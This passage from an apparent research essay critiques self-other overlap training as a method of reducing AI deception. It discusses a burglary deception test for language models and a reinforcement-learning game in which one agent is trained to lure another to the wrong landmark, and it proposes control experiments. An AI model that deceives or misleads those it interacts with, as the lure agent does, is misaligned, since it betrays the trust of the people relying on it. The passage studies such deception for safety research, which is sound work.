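The self-other distance halves in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by the other three pairs. The pair about stealing and returning matters most for shared coding, because a model with a shared code for an intention must still distinguish that intention from others. If training makes the representations of all Bob's intentions alike, the model has lost information rather than formed a shared code.

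The burglary test has a related weakness, because the model and Bob have the same target. A model that has become honest will name the room with the valuable object, and so will one that confuses Bob with itself. Giving the model and Bob different targets would separate these explanations. If the model's target were a lamp and Bob's were a vase, an honest model should send Bob to the vase when he asks where to go, while a confused one might send him to the lamp.

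#### Overlap or indifference

Carauleanu and colleagues also applied the method to agents that learn from rewards. A red agent follows a blue agent because only the blue one knows which of two landmarks is the goal. They trained one blue agent to lure the red agent to the wrong landmark, and another just to reach the goal. After overlap training, the deceptive agent behaved much more like the honest one. The amount of overlap also distinguished the original honest and deceptive agents with 94% to 100% accuracy.

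In this game, the "self" input is a situation with the red agent out of sight, and the "other" input is the same situation with the red agent in view. High overlap therefore means that seeing the red agent hardly changes the blue agent's activations. The honest agent earned its reward by approaching the goal, so it had little reason to attend to the red agent, while the deceptive agent had to. The overlap the researchers measured may therefore reflect indifference to the red agent.

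A third blue agent could test this. It would earn rewards for guiding the red agent safely to the goal and waiting when it fell behind. This agent would be honest but would need to know where the red agent was. If its self-other overlap were as low as the deceptive agent's, the measure would track attention to others instead of honesty.

Further reward learning might also undo the overlap. Suppose an agent expects 10 points when it is about to collect a coin and, because of overlap, 2 points when its partner is about to. The partner's coin earns the agent nothing, so if each update halves the error, the expectation falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25. Supporters of the approach reply that people keep some empathy despite similar pressure, so other incentives or mechanisms must be able to preserve it. The experiment with the blue and red agents doesn't settle this, because the overlap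 loss was active throughout the fine-tuning. Continuing to train the agent on rewards alone would show whether its honesty lasts.

Choosing the self and other prompts is another difficulty, as *Artificial Empathy* pointed out. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest using the labels "assistant" and "user" in future work. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors depend on who is speaking, not on those labels, so the prompts would also need to vary the speaker.

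More self-other overlap might not be desirable for emotions. In Claude, the vector for another speaker's fear led to reassurance, while the vector for the present speaker's fear led to panic. If training merged the two, a model might answer a frightened user by sounding frightened itself. Researchers could check this by comparing how overlap-trained models and the original models reply to messages from people in distress.
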